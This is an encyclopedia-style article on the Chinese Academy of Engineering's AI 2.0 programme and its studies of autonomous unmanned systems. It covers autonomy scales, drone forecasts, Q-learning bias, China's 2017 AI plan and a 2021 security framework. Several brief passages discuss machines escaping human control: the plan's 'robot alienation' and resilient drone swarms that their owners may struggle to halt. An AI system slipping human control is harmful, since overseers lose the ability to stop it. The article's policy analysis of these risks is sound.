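# Autonomous unmanned systems in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's AI 2.0 studies

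## The AI 2.0 proposal and its case for autonomous machines, 2015–2016

Artificial Intelligence 2.0, or AI 2.0, is the name that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) gave in 2016 to what it saw as a new stage of artificial intelligence (AI), shaped by the internet, widespread sensors and very large datasets. The name also covers the research programme that the academy proposed for China in response. One of the programme's five directions was autonomous unmanned systems, which are machines with no operator aboard that sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act without human intervention. Examples include driverless cars, self-piloting drones and factories that run without workers. In July 2017 the Chinese government issued a national AI plan that drew on the programme (Pan, 2018, *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*).

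### The academy and its study

The CAE was founded in 1994. According to its 2022 budget (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2022), it is a ministerial-level institution directly under the State Council, China's cabinet. It accepts research commissions from the government. The budget lists carrying out the Communist Party's basic line and the country's strategic plans first among the academy's duties, so its advice comes from inside the state. Its members elect new members every two years, and membership is the highest academic title in Chinese engineering. The academy says it sets up about 150 consulting studies a year. It also runs the journal *Engineering*.

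Pan Yunhe, the computer scientist behind AI 2.0, was the academy's executive vice president from 2006 to 2014, after eleven years as president of Zhejiang University. Born in 1946, Pan earned a first degree in architecture and then a master's in computer science, and worked on computer graphics, computer-aided design and industrial design as well as AI. Georgetown University translators give these details in their notes to the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education Regarding the Establishment* (2018), which named Pan head of another advisory group. The background in design may help explain why Pan's writing on AI dwells so much on products and factories.

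The dates of the AI 2.0 study are less certain, but the academy is known to have met on 1 September 2016 to found the project's expert committee and discuss its plan. According to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), China's leadership had approved the idea, and the Ministry of Science and Technology had commissioned the academy to draw up a medium- and long-term strategy for AI up to 2030. The experts planned to work on big data, group intelligence, perception and cross-media reasoning, hybrid intelligence, unmanned systems and new applications. Some of the work may go back to 2015, but the evidence is weak. Synced (2020), a news site, gave the national plan's span as 2015–2030 when it described a paper by researchers from 12 Chinese institutions.

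The state was already interested in such machines by then. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) lists Made in China 2025, an industrial policy of May 2015 that covered robotics and smart manufacturing. The Chinese government's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (May 2016) encouraged self-driving cars, unmanned systems and robotics. The academy added a theory of why such machines belonged to AI and how they related to other kinds of research.

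The study also led to a book, Pan's *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*. The publisher describes it as the outcome of a major CAE consulting project, "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China", and credits Pan with proposing and leading the project. The sixth of the book's seven chapters covers autonomous unmanned systems.

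### Pan's diagnosis of earlier failures

Pan (2016) gave the public version of the argument in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, a five-page article in *Engineering*. One of its references was accessed on 10 December 2016, three months after the committee met, so the article is better read as a statement of a programme already under way than as what started it.

Pan starts from three setbacks. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research and, in Pan's summary, found that work on robots had no value and should stop. Pan answers that the field was still at an early stage. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began its "fifth-generation computer" project to build a machine that would draw inferences from stored knowledge using 1,000 parallel processing units. By 1992 the project had spent $850 million without a breakthrough on its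 main technical problems, and Pan concludes that software and new ideas should lead, with hardware in support. The third setback is Cyc, an attempt begun in 1984 to write down all of human common sense by hand. (Pan places it at Stanford University, but it began at a research consortium in Texas.) Search engines and big data overtook Cyc, and Pan infers that machines should gather knowledge from their environment automatically.

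Pan attributes all three to a mismatch between the projects and the information environment of their time, meaning roughly the devices, networks and data through which a society produces and shares knowledge. Pan writes that research and the information environment both drive AI forward, but that the environment is always the stronger force.

Cyc fits this diagnosis well. The other two fit it loosely, and Pan's own lessons from them concern other problems, an impatient reviewer in one case and misplaced faith in hardware in the other. But the rest of Pan's argument depends on the general claim. If the earlier projects failed because they were mismatched with their environment, then a changed environment is a reason to try again.

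Pan also argues that the environment for AI had changed in four ways. Phones, sensors and networks had added a third "space", the digital one, to the physical world and human society. Research once driven by academic curiosity now responded to demand from cities, hospitals, carmakers and factories. The goals of AI had moved from simulating a human mind on a computer to building systems that combine machines, people and networks. Data had become abundant and came in many forms at once. Pan provisionally defines AI 2.0 as the new generation of AI based on this environment and these goals.

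### The five directions

Pan proposed that China organise its research under five headings:

- Big-data intelligence turns large amounts of data into usable knowledge, and that knowledge into intelligent behaviour.
- Internet crowd intelligence links many people online to solve problems together, as in EyeWire, a game whose 165,000 volunteers helped to trace nerve cells in the retina.
- Cross-media intelligence combines text, images, sound and video so that a machine can recognise its surroundings and reason about them.
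- Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence couples people with machines so that together they do better than either would alone.
- Autonomous-intelligent systems are machines that do their work by themselves, such as unmanned vehicles and intelligent factories.

The headings overlap. A driverless car needs cross-media intelligence to interpret the road, and it needs the learning methods that Pan lists under big data to decide what to do next.

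### Machinery instead of artificial bodies

The article argues for autonomous machines in two short paragraphs that compare robots with unmanned aircraft and vehicles. Robots have been a target of AI since the field began, and many designers modelled them on living bodies. After 60 years, Pan writes, "most bionic robots that were developed failed upon application". Pan's example is a four-legged "mechanical mule" that the US military tried out before, by Pan's account, it returned to developing unmanned combat vehicles. Over the same years, unmanned aircraft and vehicles developed quickly and left robots far behind. Pan concludes that automating machinery is more effective, easier and cheaper, so research should widen from robots to autonomous machinery in general.

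Pan adds that Chinese manufacturing in particular should grasp this trend, but does not explain why. A likely reason is that China already made and bought machines on a vast scale, so it could add sensing and decision-making to equipment it already knew how to build. Elsewhere in the article, Pan reports that sales of industrial robots, which are mostly jointed arms fixed in place, rose 54% in 2014, to 56,000.

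The comparison makes engineering sense because cars and aircraft already move well, so their designers only have to replace the driver or pilot. The designers of a walking machine must first make it walk, and then solve the same problems of perception and decision.

The comparison is weak evidence, though. Pan cites one failed robot, and its failure doesn't show much about legs in general. The robot that best fits his description is the LS3, a pack carrier from the American company Boston Dynamics. The US Marine Corps shelved it in 2015, largely because of a fault in the power supply: its petrol engine was too loud for troops who did not want to be heard. Unmanned aircraft, his successful example, are also weaker support than they seem, since most of them still had a pilot on the ground in 2016. They showed how useful it is to take the person out of the vehicle, but not whether a machine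 could take over that person's decisions.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with Pan's own theory. If AI projects fail because the conditions of their time do not suit them, then the failure of walking robots up to 2016 does not show that walking robots are unworkable. Conditions changed as electric motors and batteries replaced the noisy engine and engineers learned to train a robot's gait in simulation before trying it on the ground. Boston Dynamics began selling Spot, an electric four-legged robot, to businesses for jobs such as inspecting industrial sites. Unitree, a maker of four-legged and later humanoid robots, started in 2016 in Hangzhou, the home of Pan's university.

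These machines are evidence against the stronger reading of Pan's case, that imitating living bodies was a dead end. They are weaker evidence against the economic reading. Unmanned aircraft were in wide use years before any walking robot found steady customers, and a planner in 2016 who wanted early returns would have done well to follow Pan's advice. Pan does not discuss how the best design depends on where a machine has to work. Wheels are cheaper on roads and factory floors, while legs and hands are better suited to stairs, rubble and rooms laid out for people. Pan did not propose giving up on robots, which appear again among the applications of autonomous systems.

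### Keeping people in, or taking them out

Two of the five directions, hybrid-augmented intelligence and autonomous unmanned systems, have conflicting aims. The first keeps a person in the system because the person adds something the machine lacks, while the second is meant to work without one.

Pan argues for keeping people involved on the basis of a forecast that machines may surpass human intelligence in specialised fields but are unlikely to do so in general intelligence within 60 years (before about 2076). Ten years on, the forecast looks far too cautious. General-purpose AI systems already outdo most specialists in large parts of mathematics and programming, and many leading researchers expect machines to match people in every field within years.

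Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017), in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, argue more strongly for the role of people and do not limit their claim to a particular period. They argue that no machine, however intelligent, can completely replace humans, because human life is uncertain and vulnerable and the problems people face are open-ended. They describe two ways to bring human thinking into AI systems. In the first, known as "human in the loop", a person works together with the machine. In the second, designers build a model of human thinking, such as intuitive reasoning or a grasp of cause and effect, into the machine's learning system.

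The second way removes much of the tension, because a car that reasons somewhat like a human driver can still drive itself, and Zheng and colleagues do discuss self-driving as an application. The tension remains under the first way. If open-ended problems always require a person, machines should run alone only where someone has limited the problem beforehand, as in a fenced yard or a factory hall, and not on public roads, which are among the most open-ended places to work.

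Pan never says which tasks belong to hybrid intelligence and which to autonomous systems. "Intelligent-driving vehicles" serve as an example of hybrid intelligence, and a few paragraphs later unmanned vehicles illustrate autonomy. Robotics and "aided education" appear among the applications of both. A charitable reading is that the two form a spectrum, from driver assistance to driverless cars, and that a machine moves along it as it improves. But someone would then have to decide when a machine may move, and on what evidence, and Pan offers no test. For autonomous systems, Pan asks for research on technology, architecture, platforms and design standards, but does not list safety, which is mentioned in the research on crowd intelligence. The introduction notes that famous scientists had warned AI "could spell the end of the human race", but Pan treats the warning as a sign of how much attention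 AI was getting.

### The special issue of January 2017

Fuller treatments of each direction came weeks later in *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering* (FITEE), a journal affiliated with the academy. In *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2017), the journal's editor-in-chief, introduced six reviews and five research papers in the January issue. The reviews dealt with the move from big data to knowledge, crowd intelligence, cross-media analysis, machine perception, unmanned autonomous systems and intelligent manufacturing. These topics nearly match the list from the September meeting, but hybrid intelligence is missing. The review of that topic by Zheng and colleagues, which made the case for keeping people involved, appeared in the next issue, a month later. Two of the research papers also dealt with autonomous machines, one on combining cameras, laser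 scanners and map data in self-driving cars, and the other on how software agents form teams for a task.

Pan had by then proposed the study, written its founding article and edited the journal that published its reviews. The group around him remained small. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology appointed Pan to head a 27-member committee to advise the government on AI. Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists Li Wei, Li Bohu and Zheng Nanning, who all wrote AI 2.0 reviews, among the members. The reviews are therefore good evidence of what the programme's leaders thought, but less so of whether anyone outside had tested their ideas. The main text on autonomous machines is the review by Zhang Tao and eight co-authors, "Current trends in the development of intelligent unmanned autonomous systems", which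 ranges from cars and drones to robots in space and at sea.

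## The January 2017 survey: seven areas, a scale of autonomy and dated forecasts

*Current trends in the development of intelligent unmanned autonomous systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines such systems as man-made systems that use advanced technology to carry out "operations or management" without human intervention. Because it includes management, the definition covers factories as well as vehicles and robots. Four of the nine authors, including the lead author Zhang Tao, worked on automation at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The others came from Zhejiang University, Beihang University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (a separate body from the CAE), in Hefei and Shenyang. Several of them reviewed their own employers' work. The survey's examples include driverless cars from Hefei, a Beihang nursing bed that doubles as a chair, and a Shenyang robot that dives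 under Arctic ice.

The survey includes some systems that do not meet its own definition. Surgical robots, tethered submersibles and the bomb-disposal robots used in Iraq and Afghanistan normally have a person at the controls. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by including systems that "may be developed into" autonomous ones, so the survey is better read as a list of candidates for autonomy than of machines that were already autonomous.

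### The seven areas

One of the seven areas, AI techniques, applies to all the others. The other six are kinds of machine: road vehicles, drones, service robots, space robots, marine robots and unmanned factories.

The survey's evidence on road vehicles is mostly speeds and distances. A Hongqi car fitted out by China's National University of Defense Technology drove itself on the highway at 130 km/h, with a top speed of 170 km/h. Google had tested its cars over 1.4 million miles. Tesla had collected 780 million miles of data, but from customers' cars with drivers at the wheel, so its figure is not comparable with Google's.

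In the survey's section on AI techniques, Zhang and colleagues also wrongly state that Google had put its unmanned car on sale in California while Tesla's was still in testing. People could already buy Tesla's car, but Google never sold one. The section on road vehicles mentions only road tests of Google's car. FITEE accepted the manuscript ten weeks after receiving it, which may be why nobody caught the contradiction.

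The section on service robots covers Apple's voice assistant Siri, the Roomba floor cleaner and even the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone that the survey calls the "MQ-9 Death". Japan's ETS-VII satellite had performed the first autonomous grasping experiment in space, and the authors anticipate unmanned research stations on the Moon. They also predict that robots, computer-controlled machine tools, driverless trucks and automated warehouses will carry out every process in a factory. Much of the factory section is about standards, because the United States, Germany and China had each drawn up a different reference model for smart manufacturing and a company needs a single one to follow.

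### Perception, then learning from reward

Zhang and colleagues say machine learning supports these machines in two stages. The machine first turns raw sensor data into a description of its surroundings, and then learns which action to take.

For vision, the first stage uses convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns, then shrink the result by keeping only the largest or the average response in each patch. Repeating these steps produces more abstract descriptions. For example, the network can combine edges into shapes, and shapes into a pedestrian. For speech and other sequences, the survey describes recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next.

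The second stage is reinforcement learning. The machine tries actions, receives rewards and gradually forms a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. In the version that the survey explains, called Q-learning, the machine keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

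Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one.

Taking the maximum causes the overestimation. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and the machine's estimate of each is either +1 or −1, independently and with equal chance. Three of the four equally likely combinations contain at least one +1, so the larger estimate averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The update then passes this inflated value back to the situations that lead there. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derived separate limits for overestimates and underestimates, and found that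 the maximum can amplify overestimates, while a tighter limit holds for underestimates. These are limits on how large the errors can get, so a particular run may not show the difference.

If the machine overrated every action by the same amount, it would still choose correctly. Uneven errors do harm when they lead it to choose a bad action that it has overrated.

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to value it. In the example, the first set still selects whichever action it overrates, but the second set's estimate for that action is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the average is 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) extended this idea to neural networks after finding large overestimates in some Atari games. In this method, the current network chooses the action, and an older copy of it, the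 "target network", values that action. Because one is a copy of the other, the two networks tend to make the same errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as partial.

The survey mentions the bias and the remedy but explains the remedy wrongly. Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to "combining Q-learning and deep models", but the deep Q-network, the earlier method with the bias, already did that. The improvement comes from separating the choice of an action from the estimate of its value.

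It is doubtful that much of this applied to real vehicles in 2016. The survey's main example of reinforcement learning is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Go has a limited set of moves, whereas a steering wheel can turn to any angle, and a program can't compare infinitely many angles one by one. The survey does point to deep deterministic policy gradient, a method for such cases in which a second network proposes the action directly. It gives no example of a car or drone on the market that had learned to steer this way.

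### Drones: grades of control and the place of the human

The survey covers drones in the most detail and gives dated forecasts only for them. Zhang and colleagues sort drones into three grades of control. Under remote control, a person flies the aircraft. Under automatic control, the aircraft holds its height, speed and route by itself but follows a programme fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues place most drones of 2016 in this grade. Under autonomous control, the aircraft changes its own plan when conditions change. For example, it leaves its route to avoid a collision and returns once the danger has passed.

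Condor, a late-1980s American aircraft built for the defence research agency DARPA, illustrates the difference between the last two grades. It flew from take-off to landing with no manual control, and its ground station had no control stick. Condor acted "without human intervention", in the words of the survey's opening definition, but it was largely automatic on the survey's scale of control because its engineers had programmed the whole flight beforehand.

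The survey also distinguishes three positions for the human. A person in the loop operates the drone. A person on the loop only checks that nothing goes wrong while the drone carries out its programme. A person off the loop acts as a commander, assigning the task but no longer monitoring or controlling the flight in real time. According to the survey, drones in 2016 were gradually moving from having a person in the loop to having one on the loop.

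A third line of development is for the drone to plan its own route, then make decisions about its task, and finally cooperate with other drones. The survey says that drones facing a complex mission "will not need people to assign tasks or make decisions", which seems to contradict its description of a commander who assigns tasks. It probably means that a person will give the drone a mission and the drone will divide it into tasks, since it also mentions "mission understanding and decomposition". The difference hardly matters for crop spraying, but it matters a great deal for an armed drone, because the survey doesn't say whether the person or the drone would choose the target.

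### The ten-level scale and the forecasts

For its forecasts, the survey borrows a scale from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005). The directors of the American armed services' research laboratories had adopted ten levels of autonomy:

1. Remotely guided
2. Real-time health and diagnosis (the aircraft checks its own condition)
3. Adapts to failures and flight conditions
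4. Replans its route on board
5. Group coordination
6. Group tactical replanning
7. Group tactical goals
8. Distributed control
9. Group strategic goals
10. Fully autonomous swarms

The roadmap puts the Predator, which a pilot flies from the ground, at level 2. Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance aircraft that mostly flies itself, came "almost to Level 3". A planned family of combat drones, the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems, was to demonstrate at least level 6, but the Pentagon ended the programme in 2006.

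The survey's forecasts combine this scale with a chart of the three lines of development:

| | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Remote | Automatic | Autonomous |
| Human | In the loop | On the loop | Off the loop |
| Drone's own abilities | Plans its route | Makes decisions | Cooperates with other drones |
| Ten-level scale | Below 3 (military drones, from the 2005 roadmap) | 7 or 8 | 9 or 10 |

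Zhang and colleagues also predict that many civilian fields will use drones widely by 2020, and that by 2030 the "coverage" of drone applications, a term they do not define, will reach 50% in aerospace and some other industries.

The survey gives no method for any of these numbers, and its starting point was out of date. It presents "below level 3" as the current state of military drones, but the figure comes from an eleven-year-old document that predates the first flight, in 2011, of the X-47B, one of the aircraft the survey calls most advanced. The American roadmap did give a reason to expect progress. It stated that full autonomy would need computers to match the human brain in speed, memory and the quality of their algorithms, and it projected parity in speed for around 2015. It also acknowledged that nobody knew how much software would amount to thinking.

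The forecasts for 2020 also contradict one another. Automatic control means following a fixed programme, while level 7 or 8 means a group of aircraft that pursues tactical goals and shares control among its members. No aircraft could do both. Perhaps the chart describes the typical drone and the levels describe the best one, but the survey does not say so.

The scale adds to the confusion because it measures two things. Levels 1 to 4 describe the autonomy of a single aircraft, and levels 5 to 10 describe groups. A lone drone that avoided every obstacle and replanned its whole mission would stay at level 4, but a simple drone that kept formation with others might reach level 5. Most civilian work, such as filming or inspecting power lines, needs only one aircraft, so "level 7 or 8 by 2020" is a strange target for it.

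### The case against levels

American defence advisers had rejected this kind of scale more than four years before the survey appeared. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Defense Department had paid for, and recommended that the department abandon such levels. The board gives independent advice and does not set policy. The survey's 101 references do not include the board's report.

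The board objected mainly that a machine does not operate at a single level of autonomy, because it performs many functions at once and people may control some while the computer handles others. Global Hawk mostly flies itself, but according to *Outsourcing War to Machines*, people decide where it goes and control its sensors. The division of work also changes during a mission, so a single number for the whole flight does not show when a person matters most.

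The board also thought that levels led to bad engineering because they drew attention to the computer and away from how it and its operator work together. Engineers who treated the levels as a series of goals added functions one by one, and the resulting systems were brittle and needed extra staff to cover the gaps. The board wanted designers to decide openly which functions to give to the person and which to the machine, in each phase of a mission and at each level of command, and to state the trade-offs. It also denied that fully autonomous systems exist, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

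This criticism applies most strongly when levels are used as a target or a forecast, as they are in the survey. It matters less when they are used as rough shorthand. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a Mitchell Institute briefing on US Air Force drones, still proposes levels from 1 to 5, but it separates the functions needed to fly from those needed for the mission and for teaming with other aircraft. This answers part of the board's criticism, because a drone can then rank high at flying and low at teamwork.

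### Marine robots on three axes

Zhang and colleagues do something similar in their section on marine robots, rating the robots separately on cognition, control and "swarm intelligence", each on a six-step scale. This makes the section more careful than the one on drones.

Cognition begins with collecting data and avoiding collisions. The next steps are classifying objects, recognising them, and mapping the surroundings while keeping track of the robot's own position. After these come drawing inferences and, finally, understanding what a scene means. The chart and the text divide the lower steps slightly differently but give the same order. Control includes remote control, pre-programmed missions, diagnosing failures and autonomous operation. The swarm axis covers keeping formation, planning and replanning tasks, cooperating and exploring together. It also includes "duty", in which the robots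 understand a job, divide it among themselves and solve it without help.

According to the survey, most progress had come on the control axis. Seawater hinders progress on the swarm axis. Radio fades within a short distance in it, so robots below the surface communicate by sound, which weakens and distorts on the way and travels at only about 1,500 metres per second. A message and its reply would take four seconds between two robots three kilometres apart. At a speed of 1.5 metres per second, each robot would move six metres in that time, making it hard to hold a tight formation. The survey reports that under these conditions even formation control and cooperation were still at the academic research stage.

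The Shenyang institute's Arctic robot illustrates the board's point about changing levels of autonomy. It follows a pre-programmed mission under the ice, but when it finds something interesting, an operator can take over through an optical fibre during the same dive.

The section also departs from Pan's view that robots modelled on living bodies had failed. The authors agree that most robotic fish, crabs, snakes and turtles were not yet good enough for practical work, but expect new materials, energy sources and sensors to change that.

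### Safety as reliability

The survey's remarks on safety are spread over several areas, with no section devoted to the subject. For road vehicles, Zhang and colleagues list reliability and testing methods among the unsolved problems. For drones, they write that an aircraft with the human off the loop "should have a high level of safety and reliability", but they do not say how high that level should be or how to measure it. They want marine robots to be reliable enough to survive harsh conditions.

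Physical contact is the main concern where people and robots share a space. The survey describes soft materials as safe and predicts that protecting astronauts will become an important part of space robot design. Its section on service robots is meant to cover "security technology", which probably includes safety, since Chinese uses one word for both. But after one sentence on the topic's growing importance, the section moves on to products such as a robotic arm, a surgical system and a robot that loads a dishwasher, and it doesn't explain how people near them are protected.

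The survey's position on human control is mixed. For space robots, it recommends research into the advantages of keeping a human in the loop and calls for control systems that let people step in by several means, including voice. On the same page, it expects control to become semi-autonomous and finally fully autonomous. For drones, it treats human involvement mainly as something that better hardware and software will make unnecessary.

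In nearly all these remarks, a safe machine is one that keeps working and does not injure the people beside it. This standard is necessary but narrow. A drone could fly perfectly and still attack the wrong target because it misread the scene or someone gave it a bad order. The survey also predicts that autonomous control will bring "some flight uncertainties" along with better "security", but it does not discuss how testers could show that an aircraft is safe when its behaviour is harder to predict.

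The survey does not discuss misuse, legal responsibility or machines that escape human control. This is partly excusable in an 18-page review of technical trends. But the survey describes military drones as "a kind of weapon" and forecasts that by 2030 nobody will need to watch drones in flight, without considering who would be responsible for an attack that nobody was watching.

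## From the national plan to a first safety framework, 2017–2022

China's State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's best in AI by 2020, lead in some AI technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists on China and technology, gives the whole text in English.

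### Autonomous machines in the plan

The State Council's goal for 2020 was "important progress" in five fields: big-data intelligence, cross-media intelligence, swarm intelligence, hybrid intelligence and autonomous systems. These are Pan's five directions with the second and third swapped. The translators use "swarm intelligence" for Pan's crowd intelligence, so groups of robots belong under autonomous systems, not swarm intelligence.

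The state set out what it wanted from autonomous machines in three lists of research tasks. The list of basic theories includes a theory of how unmanned systems sense, decide and act together, and how they work with people. The list of key technologies includes self-driving for road vehicles, ships and trains; robots for service, space, marine and polar work; unmanned factories; and operating systems for such machines. The list of support platforms covers shared technology and test facilities for much the same machines.

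The plan's English translation omits drones from the list of technologies, although it includes them among the platforms. This is probably a translation error, because *Intelligent unmanned systems* (Wu and Zhang, 2020) lists "autonomous control of UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones) in its summary of the plan's technology section.

All six kinds of machine in the survey by Zhang and colleagues appear in the plan, four of them (service robots, space robots, marine robots and factories) in the same order. The State Council added driverless trains, which had no counterpart in the survey, as well as ships and polar robots. Ships and polar robots were small additions, since the survey's marine section already covered an Arctic robot and mentioned robots that combine a surface vessel with a diving vehicle.

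The match is good evidence that the plan drew on the academy's programme. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, provides some outside support, stating that the science ministry also decided to make "AI 2.0" a state megaproject.

It is much weaker evidence that the survey itself shaped the plan. The academy's expert committee met in September 2016, and FITEE received the survey's manuscript on 19 October, so both texts may contain material copied from the same working list. The plan also omits the survey's most distinctive content, the ten-level scale and the dated forecasts of autonomy. The plan's numerical targets are for the size of the AI industry, whose core was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030. The academy was also not the only group asking for such a programme. Kania notes that Li Yanhong,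 the head of the search company Baidu, had promoted a "China Brain" plan since 2015, and thinks later policy may partly reflect such lobbying.

The plan also inherited Pan's unclear boundary between hybrid intelligence and autonomous systems. Its hybrid platforms include "human-in-the-loop" driving systems and tests of joint driving by people and machines, while its autonomous platforms include self-driving cars.

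### Military and civilian use

The plan has a separate section on military-civilian integration, the policy of sharing technology and facilities between the armed forces and the civilian economy. The State Council wanted common technical standards, transfers of AI in both directions, and regular coordination among universities, companies, research institutes and military industry. The military uses it named were command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction", which Kania takes to mean planning, war-gaming and simulation.

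That section does not mention unmanned systems. But elsewhere the State Council asked military and civilian users to share all the support platforms, including the one for autonomous unmanned systems. A facility that tests driverless cars or drones could therefore serve the armed forces too.

Kania reads these provisions as a way to give the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, quick access to private companies' advances, and counts self-driving systems among the easier advances to adapt. Members of a military expert group on unmanned systems had reportedly visited a test area intended for both military and civilian vehicles, though Kania found only one source mentioning the group. Kania's other example is Li Deyi, a PLA major general with ties to the CAE who also worked on self-driving cars.

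Kania is cautious about how far this had gone by November 2017, and her evidence is stronger on the leadership's intentions than on its achievements. The PLA preferred to buy from the state defence industry, private companies had trouble meeting its standards, and some might not want the work. Software trained for civilian tasks may also need retraining on military data, which the PLA would first have to collect and share.

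The same report found that Chinese military thinking on human control was unsettled. Some PLA writers expected combat to become too fast for human thought, so that commanders would supervise machines without taking part in each decision. Kania thought the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take people out of the loop, but noted that PLA leaders like to keep decisions at the top and may not want to hand them to software. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, expected a hybrid of human and machine to be the highest form of intelligence.

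### The plan's safety provisions

The survey had treated safety mostly as reliability. The State Council took a wider view and called for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI".

The State Council wanted safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots first, because their use was already fairly well established. The stated aim was a legal foundation for "the rapid application of new technology", so the rules were meant to speed up deployment as well as restrain it. The State Council also wanted research on civil and criminal liability, and a system of traceability and accountability. For a driverless car, this would presumably mean records that investigators could use to reconstruct a crash, and a law specifying whether the maker, the owner or someone else is liable. Regulators were to hold designers accountable and supervise how people used the finished product.

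The plan mentions "robot alienation" in only half a sentence, as one of the problems that countries should study together, and does not define it. In both Chinese and English, "alienation" is a Marxist term for people's own creations coming to dominate them. The phrase probably refers to robots that turn against their makers or escape their control. If so, the Chinese government had put loss of control on its research agenda by 2017.

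The State Council's plan was for China to have "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025. This is the plan's most relevant target for autonomous machines but one of its vaguest, because the State Council did not say what a regulator must be able to assess or stop. The industry target for the same year, 400 billion yuan, is easier to check.

These provisions are also not part of the research tasks. None of the three entries on autonomous unmanned systems includes work on safety. A separate platform was to develop security tests for AI algorithms in general, but a laboratory working from those three entries would have had no instruction to study how autonomous machines fail or how people could regain control of them.

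### The 2020 editorial: a partnership with machines

In 2020 the academy organised a special issue of FITEE on unmanned systems. Wu Cheng, last author on the 2017 survey, and Zhang Tao, its first author, wrote the editorial. They call "man-machine integration" the highest level of unmanned systems and describe people and machines as partners, with the machine neither a servant nor a replacement.

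This seems to reverse the survey's forecast that by 2030 people would only assign tasks to drones and no longer watch them fly. Wu and Zhang give some support for that reading in their editorial, where they write that people who control several unmanned systems together can make them more efficient and flexible, and that unmanned systems may be inefficient at much labour-intensive work.

But they keep the old definition almost word for word, including the phrase "without any human intervention", and they do not mention the forecast. By integration they mainly mean connecting a person's nervous system to a machine to make up for weak senses or movement, especially in disabled and elderly people. Two of the issue's ten papers are about exoskeletons, powered frames that a person wears. An exoskeleton needs a person inside it, so it says little about whether a drone needs a person watching it.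 (It also fails the editorial's own definition of an unmanned system.)

The editorial is best read as a change of emphasis. Wu and Zhang base their case for partnership on what people and machines can do better together, whereas an argument for keeping someone on the loop would have to address errors and responsibility. A commander who sends out ten drones and then stops monitoring them could still count as the drones' partner in Wu and Zhang's sense.

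### A security framework for cooperating machines

A year later, *Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned System Cooperation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covered the dangers more fully. Published in *Strategic Study of CAE*, another of the academy's journals, it deals with groups of drones, vehicles or ships that coordinate among themselves. The article's Chinese page, *多无人系统协同中的人工智能安全探索* (2021), lists five authors from the Beijing Institute of Technology, which has long-standing ties to China's defence industry, and Tongji University in Shanghai.

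Shi and colleagues criticize the national plan's theory of cooperative control for dealing mostly with how to make cooperation work and not elaborating on the security risks. The plan's text supports this criticism. They divide security into "endogenous" security, which concerns the system itself, and "derivative" security, which concerns harm to everyone else.

#### Security within the system

Shi and colleagues put communication first, because machines in a group constantly exchange messages with each other and with their owner. An enemy could cut the link, steal or alter the data, or take control of the machines. They consider losing control worse than losing data, because the machines can act in the world. They propose encryption, storage that outsiders cannot reach, and two-way authentication, in which each machine and headquarters prove their identities to each other.

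These are sound defences against spies and impostors. They do less against jamming, since even an encrypted message cannot get through a blocked channel. Someone must decide in advance whether a drone that loses contact should land, return or carry on with its task. For an armed drone, this may be the most important decision about human control, and the article does not discuss it.

The second problem is whether the group decides correctly and keeps doing so as it learns. Shi and colleagues expect future groups to learn and upgrade themselves, and they see the direction of this "evolution" as a new security challenge. They want researchers to discover the laws that govern this evolution and designers to add "imaginary enemies" to the training: simulated attacks and deceptive inputs that the machines learn to withstand.

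Such training can make a system more robust, at least against attacks similar to those it has met, but it does not show that the system is pursuing the right goal. Drones that have practised against imaginary enemies will be better at completing their task, even if they have learned that task wrongly. How to keep a system learning in the right direction remains an open problem.

The third part is architecture. Each machine needs adequate sensors, processors and radios, and the network that joins them must detect faults and rearrange itself. Shi and colleagues recommend a layered structure of clusters, which lets the group reorganise and continue when some members fail. A group that can continue after losing members and links is hard for an enemy to stop, but they do not mention that its owner may also find it hard to stop. They want the owner to keep control, but propose no dependable way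 to halt the whole group.

#### Harm to others

The article discusses accidents and crime as threats to public safety. Interference can ruin a drone display, unmanned vehicles can block traffic, and criminals can use groups of cheap, anonymous drones to cause mass casualties. Shi and colleagues call for inspecting manufacturers, registering owners under their real names, and giving every legal drone an "identity certificate". Registration helps police trace careless owners, but someone planning an attack can build a drone or buy one and not register it.

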